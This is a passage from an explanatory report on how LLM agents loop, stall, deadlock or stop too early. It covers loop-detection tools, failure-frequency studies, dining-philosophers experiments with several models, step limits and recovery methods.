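Another case comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. It repeats this for as long as the model returns nothing usable.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, the language model cut these to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The most common patterns were retries without a cap (17 cases), tool calls without a cap (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). In the six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to find, for instance because it was a framework default.

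### What the 68 cases leave open

Of the tool's 74 alarms, 68 were right, a *precision* of 91.9%. The 47 affected projects make up 0.7% of the total. That figure is at best a lower limit on *prevalence*, the share of all projects with such a loop, because it leaves out projects whose loops the tool missed.

To look for cases that IAL-Scan missed, the researchers had a coding agent and a plain language model search the same code, then reviewed 239 places that only those two had flagged and found that seven were real. But this search covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan already had a candidate, so nobody looked for missed loops in the other 6,285. IAL-Scan's language model filtering also varies between runs. In two repeat runs, it found 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases.

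"Confirmed" means that the reviewers read the code and found nothing that guarantees that the loop will end. They did not see an agent get stuck in a loop, and the model in bisheng may nearly always stop after a search or two. Such loops do occur in practice. The paper cites a 2024 bug report from a user of the CrewAI framework, whose agents looped endlessly when allowed to delegate to each other, and a 2026 report of a LangGraph agent that looped until it hit the framework's limit.

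IAL-Scan also deliberately excludes any lack of progress that doesn't show in the code. The backup agent passes if it has a 200-step cap, even if it spends all 200 steps on irrelevant logs. IAL-Scan can also flag an agent that always reports after five steps, because the agent has no cap.

### How often recorded runs contain loops

Researchers can use recorded runs to measure how often agents loop or stall. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, sampled five weeks of real coding sessions at Meta. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and kept the failed runs, which were 536 of the 600. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) examined agents that carry out investigations.

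| Study | What it counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | "Infinite loops" | 5.2% of about 42,800 sessions |
| Luan and colleagues | "Repeated or stalled progress" | 54% of failed runs; the main problem in 13% |
| *Think Locally, Explain Globally* | "Step repetition", with Gemini 3 Flash | 71% of successful runs, 59% of failed ones |

These figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. At Meta, a language model flagged a session if the agent made the same or similar calls three or more times in a row, kept editing the same file, or reasoned at length without advancing. The researchers required at least 80% of such flags to be right. If that held across the sample, at least 4% of sessions contained a real loop, plus any the model missed. Every recorded session ended, so none of these loops was infinite. The rate was higher with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6%)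 than with Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), although developers may have given Opus harder work.

Luan and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required an agent to repeat itself after the run had already shown that its plan could not work. A single justified retry did not count, nor did a retry with new information. If an agent was stuck on something unresolved but did not repeat itself, the annotators put the run in a different category, so the 54% leaves out plain halts. The annotators also agreed less about this category (κ = 0.37) than about the other three (0.69 to 0.72), which suggests that even people who read the whole trace often disagree about when persistence becomes a stall.

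These categories come from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025. MAST has 14 kinds of failure and separates repeating steps from not recognising that the task is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives 15.7% for repeating steps, 12.4% for not recognising completion and 6.2% for stopping early. It presents these as rates in its own runs, but they appear to be MAST's original figures. Given the rates in the table, 15.7% can't be the share of the paper's own runs with repetition.

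Repetition was more common in the successful runs than in the failed ones, so repetition alone is a poor sign of failure. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, therefore define a "step loop" as repeating earlier steps *without justification*. Rereading a log after it has changed would be justified. Their tool, AgentScope, converts each step into a record of its purpose, action and any signal that the work is complete. A language model then checks the records for each kind of failure. They tested AgentScope partly on successful runs into which they had inserted failures, and its accuracy on that dataset ranged from 28% to 54%. Because the failures were inserted, the dataset can't show how common step loops are.

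### Agents that wait for each other

Computer scientists have studied mutual waiting since 1965, when Edsger Dijkstra posed what became the *dining philosophers* problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork and hold on to it, they wait forever, which is called a *deadlock*. Picking up a free fork is always allowed, so no single step breaks a rule.

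In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) ran the dining philosophers problem with five copies of a language model. At each of up to 30 steps, a copy could take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it held, or wait. The table shows how often the group deadlocked when the copies could not exchange messages, in 20 or 30 episodes per condition.

| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
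|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

Random choices did best when all the philosophers acted at once, although GPT-5.2's result was too close to distinguish from them. Copies of the same model in the same position tend to make the same choice, which produces the deadlock. Claude failed differently when the philosophers acted one at a time. About 36% of its actions were "wait", and the philosophers held single forks until time ran out.

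These percentages overstate how often the agents were permanently stuck. An episode counted as a deadlock as soon as all the forks were taken and nobody held two, although any philosopher could still have released a fork.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0% when the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who fails to get it holds nothing, which breaks the circle of waiting. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought the rate to 0%, but a single round left it at 87%, probably because the agents could announce their plans but not adjust them. Letting the agents remember earlier steps made no detectable difference. Two agents that share the backup server would therefore do better with a fixed rule about who goes first than with a longer memory.

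Avoiding deadlock doesn't mean that anyone eats. In a second study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the same researchers scored each episode with a reward of 1 for avoiding deadlock, up to 0.5 for meals, and small penalties for uneven meals and idle turns. With five philosophers and five rounds, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in 16.7% of episodes and never ate. Its average reward was

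1 × 0.833 − 0.1 × 0.062 = 0.827,

where 0.062 is the share of idle actions. GPT-5.4 managed about 1.4 meals per episode but deadlocked more often, in 53% of episodes, and earned only 0.454. "Never deadlocks" is a safety property, so a group that never eats can satisfy it, just as an idle agent never deletes a file. The other three closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7, deadlocked in 10% to 30% of episodes. Stronger models have appeared since.

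### Agents that stop too early

Developers' bug reports describe runs that fail to stop as well as runs that stop too soon. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorted such reports and found that 22.0% concerned how the systems coordinate and execute their agents. One AutoGen user complained that "termination on the receiving agent doesn't terminate the program". A Flowise user reported that a chain of agents stopped after the first one. The 22.0% is a share of reports, not of runs, and a fault that affects thousands of people may appear in only one report.

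Some early stops probably happen because agent programs usually end a run when a reply contains no tool call. The agent program in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes an exception only if the previous tool call failed. Under this rule, if the backup agent writes "Next I'll read the disk log" but leaves out the call, the run ends and the user sees an agent that promised to continue and then went silent. A completion gate would catch this.

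### Why a step limit does not deliver the report

A step limit makes F done true but doesn't help make F report true. A program that stops a looping backup agent at step 200 turns the loop into an early stop, which uses less compute and is easier to detect. As with any timeout, the agent still owes the report, so escalation or another fallback has to follow.

It is also hard to choose a limit that separates stuck runs from long ones. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a comparison in which failed coding runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. When the gap is near 12%, a limit short enough to stop most failures early would also cut off many successes.

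### What repetition detectors miss

Many agent programs therefore also look for repeated calls. The builders of the terminal agent added such a detector after they saw agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist, which their step limits were too coarse to catch. Three versions of the idea work like this:

- The terminal agent's program computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of each call's tool name and arguments and compares it with those of the 20 most recent calls. It catches a loop within three repetitions.
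- The program in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts identical calls in a row. It sends the agent a reminder after five and ends the run after eight if they keep failing in the same way.
- *DeLoop* (2026) counts a repeat only if both the call and its result match those of an earlier step. In its example, an agent that is counting groups of servers runs the same search three times and gets the same server each time, because it never marks that server as visited.

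Their definitions imply the following results for the backup agent:

| What the agent does | Hash of recent calls | Identical calls in a row | Same call and same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to read a missing file eight times | caught | caught | caught |
| Alternates between two unchanged logs | caught | missed | caught |
| Asks every hour whether the disk has arrived, and gets "not yet" | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
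| Reads a new but irrelevant log each time | missed | missed | missed |

The last row is the endless investigation described at the beginning. Every call has new arguments and a new result, so no detector of this kind can catch it. Even a trivial change, such as reading lines 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 100, produces a new hash.

Agents often do useless work without repeating themselves exactly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) looked for three kinds of waste: fetching code the agent had already retrieved, writing nearly identical scripts, and rerunning tests when nothing had changed. Depending on the agent and model, 79% to 98% of tasks contained at least one of these, and together they accounted for 7% to 23% of the cost. A detector that looks only for exact repeats would miss most of the near-identical scripts and much of the repeated fetching.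 These agents were not necessarily stuck. To tell waste from a stall, a detector would need to measure progress, for instance by counting the suspects that the backup agent has ruled out.

### After the loop is broken

A short message to the agent often ends a loop that a detector has caught. In *RADAgent* (2026), which runs genetic analyses with open models, an instruction to stop and summarise ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran until they hit the cap on calls. At Meta, a second model watched the coding agent and sent it advice. Among sessions that needed only one intervention, 94% of the looping agents recovered, according to a language model that read the next 15 steps. That figure overstates the recovery rate, because agents that kept looping were likely to need a second intervention and so be excluded from the group.

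Recovery here means only that the agent stopped repeating itself and moved forward, whether or not it finished the task. Luan and colleagues measured finished tasks, and their results were much lower. Up to three fresh starts repaired only 3 of the 69 runs in which a stall was the main problem. Their method returns to the first suspicious step, tells the agent what went wrong there and lets it continue. With a single attempt, it repaired 20% of failures of all kinds, compared with 7% for up to three fresh starts. The program around the backup agent should therefore keep the request open after a successful nudge, until the report arrives or the user withdraws the request.
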